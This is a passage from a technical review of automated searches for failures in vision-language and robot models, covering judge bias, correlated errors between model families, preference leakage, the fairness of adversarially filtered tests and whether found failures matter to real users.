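How well a judge can count depends on what it has to count. *PhysCount* (2026) tested 40 models on scenes with mirrors and glass, using the strongest reasoning setting available for each. The models were consistently better at counting everything visible than at counting the physical objects, which requires recognising that a cup and its reflection are one cup. *PhysCount* tested how well models answer questions, not how well they judge answers, but an unaided judge would have to do the same counting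 to mark an answer.

*OSReward* (2026) tests 27 VLM judges of computer-use agents and reports the share of successful runs that each judge accepts and the share of failed runs that it catches. The Rogan-Gladen correction requires both figures.

### Information in place of strength

A weaker judge can be right about a stronger target if it has an easier task. Someone with the answer key can mark an exam that they couldn't pass. The pipelines supply this kind of help in several forms:

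- A marked box tells the judge which element the instruction is meant to describe. GPT-4.1 only has to compare the description with that element, while the target has to find the element.
- A crop enlarges small details, such as the icon on a button.
- The specification of a generated image can spare the judge from counting. If it lists five chair legs, the answer "four" is wrong.
- The state of a simulator shows whether the milk is in the basket, even if the camera's view is blocked.
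- Several instructions read together, as in the Diagnosis Agent's joint check, can point to a mistake. If four describe a blue icon and one a green icon, the judge knows what to check.

ProbeLLM's generator can run Python code and search the web to establish a reference answer, and GPT-5.2 then compares the target's answer with it. In the human evaluation, these comparisons agreed with people's verdicts every time, even though GPT-5.2 was also one of the targets and so sometimes judged a model as strong as itself.

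The remaining errors were in the reference answers. People found 93.6% of these answers correct, and that figure replaces a in the formula for an unaided judge. In one of the paper's experiments, GPT-5.2 failed 29% of the tests. If the same share of reference answers was correct there, about one in six of its apparent failures was false.

Extra information helps only with the part of the task it covers. A marked box makes it easy to check that "the blue icon" is blue, but the judge still has to search the whole screen to check that no other icon fits. A crop can make this worse by cutting out the other blue icons.

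A judge may also be unable to use the evidence it is given. A pipeline could show the judge the pictures from before and after an edit to confirm that the edit replaced a roll of tape with a bagel and changed nothing else. But models averaged 1.3% on spot-the-difference puzzles in *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026), compared with 77.4% for people. Telling the judge where to look would help it confirm the replacement, but not rule out changes elsewhere.

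*ROAM-Bench* (2026) found a similar limit in counting. It tests VLMs that explore a space and choose what to look at, and checks whether they have collected the views they need. Some models passed those checks and still miscounted, because they had to work out which views showed the same object. A list of objects from the simulator would have helped them, but more pictures wouldn't.

On simple visual tasks, people are still stronger judges than the best available model. *HumanSightBench* (2026) collects 2,876 questions that people find easy but on which current models show consistent weaknesses. A search for such failures can use human judgments as its standard, although people are too slow to judge every question a generator writes during training.

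## What goes wrong when one family of models writes, checks and sits the test?

Even a judge stronger than the target can give misleading verdicts if the two make the same mistakes. This is most likely when they come from one family, meaning the versions and sizes of a model that one developer builds from similar designs and training data. Using related models can distort a search through self-preference, correlated errors or leakage.

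Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own or its family's output higher than the quality warrants. Correlated errors can occur without favouritism. If two models both mistake a cup's reflection for a second cup, they will agree on the wrong count. Leakage happens through training, when a target that learned from text written by a model in the judge's family may have picked up habits that the judge rates highly.

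The direction of the error depends on which roles are related.

| Mechanism | Related roles | Effect on the reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | Judge and generator | Too high, because the judge accepts faulty questions and targets usually fail them |
| Self-preference | Judge and target | Too low, because the judge excuses wrong answers |
| Correlated errors | Judge and generator | Too high, because the judge misses the generator's mistakes |
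| Correlated errors | Judge and target | Too low, because the judge believes the target's mistakes |
| Leakage | Judge's family and the target's training data | Too low, because the judge likes the target's style |
| Leakage | Generator's family and the target's training data | Probably too low, because the questions are worded in a familiar way |

The last row is a plausible inference, not a measured effect.

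### Faulty questions that pass the check

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 questions, of which 200 are faulty, and two judges each accept 95% of the good ones. The judge unrelated to the generator accepts 20% of the faulty questions, while the related judge accepts 70% because it shares some of the generator's blind spots.

| | Unrelated judge | Related judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good questions accepted | 760 | 760 |
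| Faulty questions accepted | 40 | 140 |
| Share of all questions accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Faulty share of accepted questions | 5% | 16% |

The related judge accepts 90% of the questions instead of 80%, which makes the generator look better. When the judge and generator are related, a high validity rate is therefore weak evidence that the questions are good.

If the target model fails 10% of the good questions and 90% of the faulty ones, faulty questions make up a larger share of its failures than of the questions it was asked. With the unrelated judge, there are 76 real failures and 36 false ones, so 32% of the apparent failures are false. With the related judge, there are 126 false ones, or 62% of the apparent failures.

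Training makes this worse. In the system by Jain and colleagues, a faulty question that the judge accepts can receive as much reward as a good one, so the generator learns to write more questions like it.

### Failures that nobody reports

Now suppose all 1,000 questions are valid and have four answer options. The judge has no answer key and compares the target's answers with its own. Each model gets 100 questions wrong.

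If two models' mistakes are independent, they are both wrong on about 10 questions and choose the same wrong option on about three of them. If their mistakes are correlated, they might both be wrong on 60 questions and choose the same wrong option on 36.

| | Independent mistakes | Correlated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures reported | 97 | 64 |
| Real failures missed | 3 | 36 |
| Right answers marked wrong | 90 | 40 |
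| Precision of the search | 52% | 62% |

The correlated judge has higher precision because it less often marks a correct answer as a failure. A tester who checked only the reported failures would prefer this judge, even though it misses more than a third of the real failures.

When the search trains its generator, the 36 missed failures also earn no reward, so training moves the generator away from the weaknesses that the judge and target share.

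### How often do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same one a third of the time by chance. On average, they did so 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

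Family explained only part of this agreement. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2. Accurate models agreed more with each other even when they had different developers. A Llama VLM and a text-only Llama model related to the VLM's base model agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. VLMs that share a language model may therefore share many of its errors.

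Kim's team also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others, like the unaided judge in the example. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own family, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures similarity with the CAPA score. CAPA has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but defines chance agreement as how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. The full version uses the probability each model gives to each option, but counting answers also works. In the example with correlated mistakes, the judge and target agree on 860 right answers and 36 wrong ones, or 89.6% of the questions. Independent models would agree on 81.3%, which gives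 a score of 0.44.

The team had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. After the team controlled for each model's accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). The formats differ, but the higher acceptance rates suggest that the judge accepted many wrong answers from both models.

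Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose across 130 models, even though they compared only models from different developers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had newer judges pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different providers (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40).

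Wrong reference labels could explain part of this result. If a label is wrong, every judge that chooses the better response counts as mistaken, so accurate judges appear to err together. Suppose 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge made independent mistakes on 4% of the other pairs. Each would score about 92%, and their measured errors would correlate at about 0.49. Hossain's team found that random label errors made little difference for a group of ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels would hardly matter. Wrong labels could also help explain why accurate models seem so alike in the other two studies.

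These experiments used text, and correlated errors could be more or less common with images. The results still give good reason to doubt that two models from different companies make independent mistakes.

### Do judges favour their own family?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied self-preference in summarization. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) says the study asked models whether their own text was better than another model's. But the model's own text may really have been better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker model may be right.

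Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the two explanations using tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. They call self-preference legitimate when a judge prefers its own answer and that answer is correct. Strong models preferred their own answers more often than weak ones did, mostly because those answers were right. But strong models were also more likely than weak ones to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong.

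The second result matters more for a search, which looks for cases where the target is wrong. Legitimate self-preference does no harm here, since the judge is right to accept a correct answer. However, the judges in the experiment compared two answers, while judges in a search usually mark only one.

Tasks without checkable answers need a different method. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had a model from each of four families judge every pairing of the families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. To measure bias, they kept the family being judged fixed and changed the judge, because comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others partly measures which family writes better answers.

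| Family judged | Support from its own family's judge (%) | Average support from the other judges (%) | Family preference (points) | Simple measure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Qwen and Yi had the same preference for themselves after allowing for how the other judges rated them. The simple measure makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look fair because it doesn't account for the other judges also rating Qwen highly and Yi poorly.

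The judges' preference for their own family's answers remained when the team controlled for human verdicts on a subset of the answers. Judges found their own family's text easier to predict, and adding this predictability to the statistical model reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove predictability causes the preference, because good text might also be easier to predict. The team may have underestimated the preference, because it counted as ties the 55.4% of cases in which changing the order of the answers changed the winner.

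Koyama and colleagues provide the closest evidence for images. Twelve VLMs each wrote captions for 4,500 photographs and then scored all the captions, which gave about 1.3 million scores. After the team adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each model's captions were, all 12 models still rated their own captions higher than expected. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a perfect score to its own caption about a beekeeper and beehives, although the picture showed a pile of wood and no beekeeper.

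Models built on Qwen tended to favour each other, with positive scores in nine of 12 pairings. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different developers, also favoured each other strongly.

*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, reports no strong sign that individual judges gave lower failure rates to models from their own family than to others. However, this is the same simple comparison that was misleading in Yi's case, where it hid a weak family's bias.

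Self-preference is probably a smaller problem than correlated errors for most visual searches, because a count or a click has much less style that could bias a judge than a caption does. The experiments on captions don't measure how often a judge would mark "four" as correct when there are five chair legs.

### Leakage through training data

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows how a judge can favour a model from another family when that model's training data was written by the judge or a related model. The paper considers three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the data: they are the same model, one was developed from the other, or both belong to one family.

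In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then acted as judges, comparing these "students" with one another.

The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds the average of its win rates under both teachers. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student in 60% of contests when GPT-4o judges, but in only 40% when Gemini judges. The average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher, so that student's score is 20%. The final leakage score is the average of the two students' scores.

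For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% with Mistral students and 21.9% with Qwen students. The bias grew as the teacher's text made up more of the training data.

For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero. This could mean that neither judge favoured its student, or that both liked the same style. The score measures disagreement between the two judges, so a preference they share cancels out. Replacing one judge with the other wouldn't remove that shared preference.

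Leakage affected subjective questions most, so it should matter less for clicks and counts than for long descriptions. A tester should still check who wrote the target's training data, as well as who built the target. ShowUI, for instance, is based on a Qwen model but was trained partly on descriptions written by GPT-4o.

### The pipelines, role by role

The three pipelines in the table use related models in different places.

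| Role | Diagnosis Agent | Jain's trained generator | *SABRE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the items | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-VL | GPT-5.4, with image models from Google and Black Forest Labs |
| Checks validity | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-VL during training, Gemini 3 Flash for the final scores | People |
| Marks the answers | Bounding box | Same models as for validity | Fixed rules and a reference answer |
| Filters by difficulty | – | – | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
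| Takes the test | UGround-V1-7B and ShowUI-2B | Three Qwen models | Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Human checks | Every final instruction | Samples of 2,000 and 1,200 questions | Every item that passes the filter |

**The Diagnosis Agent.** Jandial and colleagues use GPT-4.1 for every task that needs a general VLM. The bounding box rules out self-preference in marking, because a click is scored by whether it lands inside the box, whichever company built the model.

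GPT-4.1 misses some of its own mistakes. By the counts inferred earlier, people rejected 7 of the 39 final instructions for UGround (18%). The human labels keep these mistakes out of the agent's success rate, but they can't recover failures that GPT-4.1 wrongly discarded. If GPT-4.1 misreads a correct instruction in the same way as the target, it will reject the instruction and the agent will lose a real failure.

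GPT-4.1 wrote and checked the sensitivity benchmark's instructions, and Operator, also from OpenAI, had the lowest out-of-box rate. Operator may interpret vague positions as GPT-4.1 does, which would help it with any ambiguous instructions the human reviewers missed. But familiarity with GPT-4.1's style is an unlikely explanation, because six of the other 11 models did better than Operator on the reworded clear instructions, which also started from GPT-4.1's text. Operator may just be better at difficult descriptions. A second set of instructions, written and checked by models from another company, would help show which explanation is right.

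In the trained-generator search by Jain and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash produced the final scores, so the reported failures do not depend on a Qwen judge's scores alone.

Gemini replaces Qwen as the judge only after the generator has been trained, so the change can't affect what the generator learned. If the Qwen judge and target shared a mistake, the generator got no reward for exposing it, and training did not encourage similar questions. Gemini can mark only the questions that the generator ended up writing.

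Using a related judge could affect the comparison between targets. The newest target, Qwen3-VL-8B, had the lowest failure rate and belongs to the same generation as the training judge, Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking. It is probably a better model, but a closely related judge would also have missed more of its mistakes, so the generator would not have learned from them. Training against Qwen3-VL-8B with a judge from another family would show how much this matters.

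Jain's team calls Gemini's assessment unbiased, but keeping Gemini out of training doesn't make its mistakes independent of Qwen's.

*FuzzingRL* has a similar overlap, since GPT-4o was the main judge in training and also one of the models tested later. If GPT-4o graded its own answers in that test, its failure rate of about 16% is probably too low.

In SABRE, Lan and colleagues rule out more of these problems than the other two teams do. They have people check every item and use fixed rules to mark the answers, so no model can bias the marking towards its own family.

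Related models can still affect which items enter the test. Gemini 3.5 Flash removes every candidate that it answers correctly, which puts it at a disadvantage when it later takes the test. Its average score was 22.3%, close to the other five models' average of 22.7%, so it might have scored above them on unfiltered items.

The filter also removes candidates that Gemini gets right but another model would get wrong. The test therefore contains Gemini's weaknesses, some of which other models share. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, helped by a score of 58% on questions about things the picture doesn't show, where Gemini scored 11%. Claude may be better at responding that it can't tell, but a test filtered by Claude would have made it look worse. Lan's team could check this by filtering with each of the six models in turn.

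GPT-5.4 wrote the specifications but scored only 18.0%, so any advantage from writing them was not enough to lift it above the average. Only one model wrote specifications, so the experiment can't rule out a smaller advantage.

### What would reduce the dependence?

An independent check is the best remedy where one exists. Researchers can use a bounding box to check a click, or a simulator to check whether a task was completed, so that the result doesn't depend on a model's misconceptions. Someone still has to check the instruction.

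Using a judge from another family is an easy change and should reduce family preference, but it does much less about correlated errors. Two models with different brand names may be very similar, so the choice of judge should depend on measured differences in mistakes. Even a different kind of judge may not help, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models.

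A panel of several judges can help if their mistakes differ. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel of n is worth with

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Their ten weaker judges had a ρ of 0.206 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The three frontier judges from different companies were worth only 1.4.

Suppose a validity check requires two judges to approve each question, and each judge accepts 20% of faulty questions. If the judges were independent, both would accept 4% of faulty questions. With a correlation of 0.56, both would accept 13%. The average correlation between frontier and smaller open-weight judges was only 0.07, at which both would accept about 5%.

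However, adding judges for their independence helps only if they are accurate enough. On the dataset where the three frontier judges did best, their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11 that included weaker judges. On the other dataset, the mixed panel was right more often, by 71.3% to 68.0%.

A mixed panel can also reduce self-preference. When Koyama and colleagues combined five VLMs, including GPT-4o, into one judge of captions, the bias toward GPT-4o's captions fell from 1.08 to 0.23 on their scale. Agreement with people rose slightly on one dataset and fell slightly on another.

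None of the three teams measured how much its choice of model families affected its results. They could do so with a crossed design, which tests every combination of families as generator, judge and target. With three families, there are 27 combinations.

Suppose a Qwen judge marks 20% of a Qwen target's answers as failures, and judges from two other families each mark 26% of the same answers as failures. The Qwen judge may be lenient with every model, so the tester also compares the judges on targets from the other families. If the Qwen judge marks 28% of those answers as failures and the other two mark 30%, general leniency accounts for 2 points of the 6-point gap. The remaining 4 points come from the Qwen judge assessing a model from its own family, whether through self-preference or shared mistakes.

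Changing only the final judge takes little compute, because the target doesn't have to answer again. Jain's team could start by publishing Qwen's and Gemini's verdicts on the same answers. A fully crossed design would take much more compute in that system, since each combination of generator, training judge and target needs its own training run.

A crossed design can't detect a mistake that all the families make, because changing the judge doesn't change the verdict. To find such mistakes, people have to label the answers themselves, including those the judge marked as correct. Human review often covers only the reported failures, so it can't find the ones the judge missed.

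In the earlier example with correlated mistakes, the judge marked 896 answers as correct, but 36 of them were wrong. A random sample of 200 of these answers would contain about eight missed failures, which gives a rough estimate of 18 to 69 among all 896. For comparison, the search reported 64 real failures.

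## Do the failures found matter for other models and ordinary users?

A search finds instructions on which one model fails, which is enough for that model's developer. Anyone else will want to know whether other models fail on them too, and whether people would ever give such instructions.

### Do other models fail the same instructions?

Jandial and colleagues tested all 12 models in their study on the correct instructions that the Diagnosis Agent had found to cause failures, about 32 for UGround-V1-7B and 36 for ShowUI-2B. They conclude that instructions that make one model fail can also make others fail. But these models fail on many ordinary instructions too, so the table also shows each model's out-of-box rate on the full sensitivity benchmark.

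| Model | Missed on the benchmark (%) | Missed of UGround-V1-7B's failures (%) | Missed of ShowUI-2B's failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 13.52 | 12.50 | 16.67 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 20.61 | 34.38 | 25.71 |
| UGround-V1-7B | 22.55 | 100.00 | 44.44 |
| InfiGUI-R1-3B | 26.52 | 34.38 | 50.00 |
| UI-R1-E-3B | 26.75 | 37.50 | 55.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 28.44 | 43.75 | 38.89 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 29.96 | 43.75 | 40.00 |
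| UGround-V1-2B | 39.54 | 62.50 | 69.44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.20 | 62.50 | 66.67 |
| ShowUI-2B | 47.20 | 62.50 | 100.00 |
| Jedi-3B | 76.20 | 59.38 | 77.78 |
| Jedi-7B | 77.39 | 75.00 | 83.33 |

On average, the 11 other models missed 48% of the instructions found against UGround, compared with 39% of the benchmark's instructions. For instructions found against ShowUI, the figures are 52% and 37%. The failures therefore transfer to some extent, but much less than the raw failure rates suggest. Jedi-7B, for example, missed 75.00% of the found instructions but also misses 77.39% of ordinary ones, so its high failure rate is not evidence of strong transfer.

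Some of the increase may also come from the agent finding failures on screen elements that are harder to locate whatever the wording. The other models' results on the seed instructions for the same elements would settle this, but the paper doesn't report them.

The miss rate rose most for UGround-V1-2B, a smaller relative of one target. It was 23 percentage points higher than usual on one set and 30 points higher on the other. Operator's miss rate hardly changed. Operator missed only four of UGround's 32 instructions, although with so few items its true miss rate could be anywhere from 5% to 28%.

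High transfer can mean that models share a weakness, perhaps because they share a base model or training data. It can also mean that the instruction is bad, since every model will fail an instruction that describes the wrong button. Low transfer suggests a fault specific to the target, a chance failure, or a better second model. It is also some evidence that the instructions are valid. Operator clicked the intended element for 28 of the 32 instructions, which would be unlikely if many were false or ambiguous.

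Xu and colleagues measured transfer to other models while their question generator was still training. The failure rate of the target, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, rose with every round, while the failure rates of three other models peaked at around the fourth round and then levelled off or fell. The generator apparently learned weaknesses common to VLMs first and weaknesses specific to the target later.

With the generator from round four, which the team kept, five other models failed between 16% and 33% of the questions:

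- GPT-4o: 16%
- Gemini 1.5 Flash: 21%
- Qwen3-VL-32B: 26%
- Llama-3.2-Vision-11B: 30%
- LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B: 33%

The model the search targeted failed 34% of the questions, and the two weakest of the other models did about as badly. This apparent high transfer is hard to judge because the results table has no comparison with questions from an untrained generator. The table also gives people a score of 100%, which may be true by definition because people decided which answers were correct.

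### Why a test aimed at one model is unfair to it

When a tester compares two models only on questions that one of them failed, the ranking depends on which model's failures the tester kept. Suppose model A fails 200 of 1,000 questions and model B fails 300, with 120 failures in common. A is the better model overall. But on the 200 questions that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 40%, because B gets 80 of them right. On the 300 that B failed, B scores 0% and A scores 60%.

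Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 text models and four existing datasets. They filtered each dataset with each model in turn. Their program, adapted from an earlier method called AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on the filter model's internal representations of the training examples. It then removes the test examples that most of these classifiers get right, and repeats the process until few such examples remain.

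Stronger filter models made the tests harder for almost every model. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would get about 33%. The scores were so close together that a few answers could change the ranking, and the ranking varied a lot from one filter to the next.

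Chance explains some of that instability, but it can't explain why models fell in the rankings when the filter was built on the same pretrained model. All but the weakest, which were already at the bottom, dropped several places, and none rose. The filtered sets also contained more examples on which human annotators disagreed, like the disputed answers Guo found among the questions VLMs fail.

Phang's team found signs of the same problem in tests that people wrote to fool a particular model. On two rounds of one such dataset, most models scored about as well as guessing, while the targeted model scored well below that.

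*Vibe-Eval* (Padlewski, Bain and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example with images. The team wrote 169 ordinary prompts and 100 hard ones, and accepted a hard prompt only if their company's model, Reka Core, got it at least partly wrong. Reka Core ranked third of 13 models on the ordinary prompts and eighth on the hard ones. It also judged the answers, but its rank fell similarly, from third to seventh, when people rated them instead. The team warns that Reka Core's score on the hard prompts is artificially low. In *SABRE*, by contrast, the model used as a filter finished close to the average of the others, so the size of the penalty for the filtering model varies.

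More recent work on text suggests that whether failures carry over to other models depends on how the search chooses its items. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) made small edits to multiple-choice questions so that one of three models would fail. Ordinary edits usually hurt all three by similar amounts. But when the search kept only edits that made the target model fail while the other two still answered correctly, the edits could change the models' ranking, so a leaderboard built from such questions would be easy to rig.

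Phang's team recommends testing many models and not using the filter model to measure how hard the test is. A fairer comparison would search against every model with the same budget, then score each model only on the failures found in the others. Jandial's table makes this comparison possible for two models. UGround-V1-7B failed on 44% of the instructions found to make ShowUI fail, and ShowUI failed on 63% of those found for UGround. UGround did better, as it does on the benchmark, but these samples are too small to prove much.

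Testing the target again on fresh runs is also sensible, because it would show how many of the search's failures were bad luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tests a similar correction for lucky leaderboard scores, which ranks models on half of the tasks and scores them on the other half. Retesting wouldn't make the ranking of models fair, because the test would still contain many of the target's real weaknesses and few of other models'.

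### A failure rate from a search and a failure rate in use

A search picks instructions because the model fails them, while users pick instructions for their own reasons. If wᵢ is the share of requests that use instruction i, and fᵢ is the rate at which the model fails it, the failure rate in use is

Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ.

Here is an invented example for the Pictures button.

| Instruction | Share of requests (%) | Failure rate (%) | Contribution to failures in use (points) |
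|---|---|---|---|
| Click Pictures | 80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Add a photo from my computer | 15 | 6 | 0.90 |
| Click the icon left of Online Pictures | 4.5 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Click the icon just left of the one for adding images from the web | 0.5 | 90 | 0.45 |

The model fails on about 3% of requests. A tester who gave each instruction equal weight would report a 29% failure rate, and a search that returned only the instruction with the highest failure rate would report 90%. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things.

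The weights also change what a developer should fix first. Removing every failure on the last instruction would lower the rate in use from 3.05% to 2.6%. Removing those on "Add a photo from my computer", which a search would probably ignore, would lower it to 2.15%. If some mistakes do much more harm than others, such as clicking Delete instead of Save, the developer should also multiply each term by the harm done, which can make a rare failure the first one to fix.

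Unusual wordings matter because, although almost any exact sentence is rare, rare sentences together make up most of what people say. Watts and Cui showed acquaintances aged 11 to 85 videos of a robot doing 12 simulated tasks and asked how they would request each task from an eight-year-old, an adult and a robot. The respondents, who never saw the benchmark's own instructions, wrote 392 phrases, of which 363 were different.

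This makes it impractical to estimate a weight for each sentence. A simpler method is to run the model on a sample of real requests, in which common kinds of wording will appear more often. Watts and Cui did this with a version of the robot model π0 that had already been trained on paraphrases. It succeeded 23.0% of the time with wordings written by people, 24.5% with deliberately convoluted ones written by a VLM, and 36.1% with the benchmark's own instructions.

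Ordinary people's requests were therefore about as hard for the robot as the convoluted ones. This is the best evidence so far that sensitivity to wording affects normal use, at least for one robot model in a simulator. The benchmark figure is based on only one phrase per task, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The convoluted phrases also didn't come from a search against π0, and such a search would probably have found harder ones.

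### Would anyone say it like that?

Srikanth's team ran a user study on the instructions from Q-DIG, its search over eight styles of wording. The 40 participants saw pictures of the start and the goal of five simulated tasks, such as picking up a Coke can. For each task, they wrote one natural instruction and one they thought would confuse the robot. They then saw three instructions in random order, one each from Q-DIG, Embodied Red Teaming and plain rephrasing by GPT-4o. They ranked them by how human they sounded and rated each on a seven-point scale.

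Q-DIG's instructions had the best average rank, 1.67, compared with 2.10 for plain rephrasing and 2.24 for Embodied Red Teaming, and the difference was statistically significant. In the ratings, Q-DIG beat Embodied Red Teaming by 1.07 points but had no significant lead over plain rephrasing.

The participants compared only 15 instructions, one per method for each task. Forty people are enough to show a preference among these instructions, but 15 instructions are too few to show much about the thousands that each method could write. An instruction can also sound more human than two alternatives and still sound unnatural. One that the team later used on a real robot was ["meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container"](project page).

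 It is hard to imagine anyone saying this about a can of Coke.

A better test would be to run the robot on the instructions that participants wrote themselves and compare the failures, but the paper reports no such results.

*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, a 2024 paper on text questions, applies a stricter standard, checking whether a supposedly adversarial test is hard for models but not for people. It found that one well-known set, Bamboogle, was easier for models than for humans. The same comparison would be useful for screen instructions, since failing to follow a description that people can't follow either isn't much of a fault in a model.

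### Does training on the failures help?

Another test is to train the model on the failing instructions. If they expose a real weakness and aren't mostly nonsense, this should help the model follow other instructions, including those that people write. But any extra variety may help a model that has seen only one wording per task, so the experiment also needs a control model trained on the same number of ordinary paraphrases.

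Srikanth and colleagues included this control in simulation. They divided each task's 50 recorded demonstrations among nine instructions, the original and eight new ones. The new instructions came from Q-DIG, Embodied Red Teaming or plain rephrasing, and the robot's movements stayed the same. The table shows average success on the original instructions and on unseen instructions from all three methods, except in the last row, which covers only unseen instructions.

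| Robot model and benchmark | No new wordings (%) | Plain rephrasing (%) | Embodied Red Teaming (%) | Q-DIG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Goal | 76.9 | 55.8 | 87.3 | 82.1 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Goal | 76.8 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| GR00T N1.6, LIBERO-Goal | 33.9 | 42.5 | 36.8 | 49.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, SimplerEnv | 37.0 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 52.2 |

Q-DIG's instructions improved every model but had no consistent advantage over ordinary paraphrases. They did better in two rows, about the same in one and worse in the last. The team points out that Q-DIG leads in SimplerEnv if one drawer-opening task is left out, but such an exception is easy to find after seeing the results.

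The largest difference, for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal, is suspicious. Training on plain rephrasings lowered the robot's success rate from 97.4% to 62.2% on the original instructions and from 90.3% to 63.4% on unseen rephrasings. The team says the model learned irrelevant quirks of the text because the rephrasings were written without seeing the scene. But the same kind of training helped the same model in SimplerEnv, so it is at least as likely that the training run went wrong. Repeating the run would show which explanation is right.

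Training on new wordings can also lower a model's success on the original instructions. GR00T's success rate fell from 77.0% to 64.8% after training on Q-DIG's instructions, and fell further with the other two sets.

The team then tested a real robot arm that had learned to push a Coke can. It succeeded in nine of ten attempts with the original instruction but failed all ten with the "aluminum beverage container" instruction. After training on other Q-DIG instructions, it succeeded in seven of ten attempts with that same instruction, an improvement too large to be luck. On a second unseen instruction, it went from eight successes to nine, which could easily be luck. This time the team did not train the robot on plain rephrasings for comparison, so the experiment shows that varied wording helps a real robot but not that the wording has to come from a search for failures.

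### Repairing movements instead of wording

Robots also fail when the instruction is clear. *Agentic-Teacher* (Teng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) repairs such failures with a coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent examines failed runs in a simulator and finds the moment where each began to go wrong. It writes a program that takes over from that moment and finishes the task, then revises the program until it works. The robot model π0 trains on the corrected runs and its own successful ones.

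The control was a copy of π0 trained only on its own successes. On LIBERO-10, a group of ten household tasks, the success rate rose from 79.4% to 81.4% for the control and to 87.8% with the corrections. On MetaWorld-10, it rose from 80.4% to 85.2% for the control and to 90.6% with the corrections. On three kitchen tasks where π0 had never succeeded, and so had no successes to train on, the corrections raised the success rate from 0% to 30.0%.

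The failures that the agent diagnosed also became rarer. In a task with two moka pots, the robot misaligned its gripper with a handle in 22% of runs before training and in none afterward. The share of runs in which its approach to the second pot was obstructed fell only from 10% to 8%. Counting each kind of failure before and after training is more informative than an overall score, and the same could be done for each kind of instruction.

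Teng's team also found that a correct repair can be useless as training data. In a smaller experiment, a model trained on the programs' raw movements never succeeded. After the team varied the movements, cut idle moments and removed runs too unlike the model's usual behaviour, the success rate reached 95.0%. So a failure may be real even if training on it doesn't help.

### Changing the instruction and leaving the model alone

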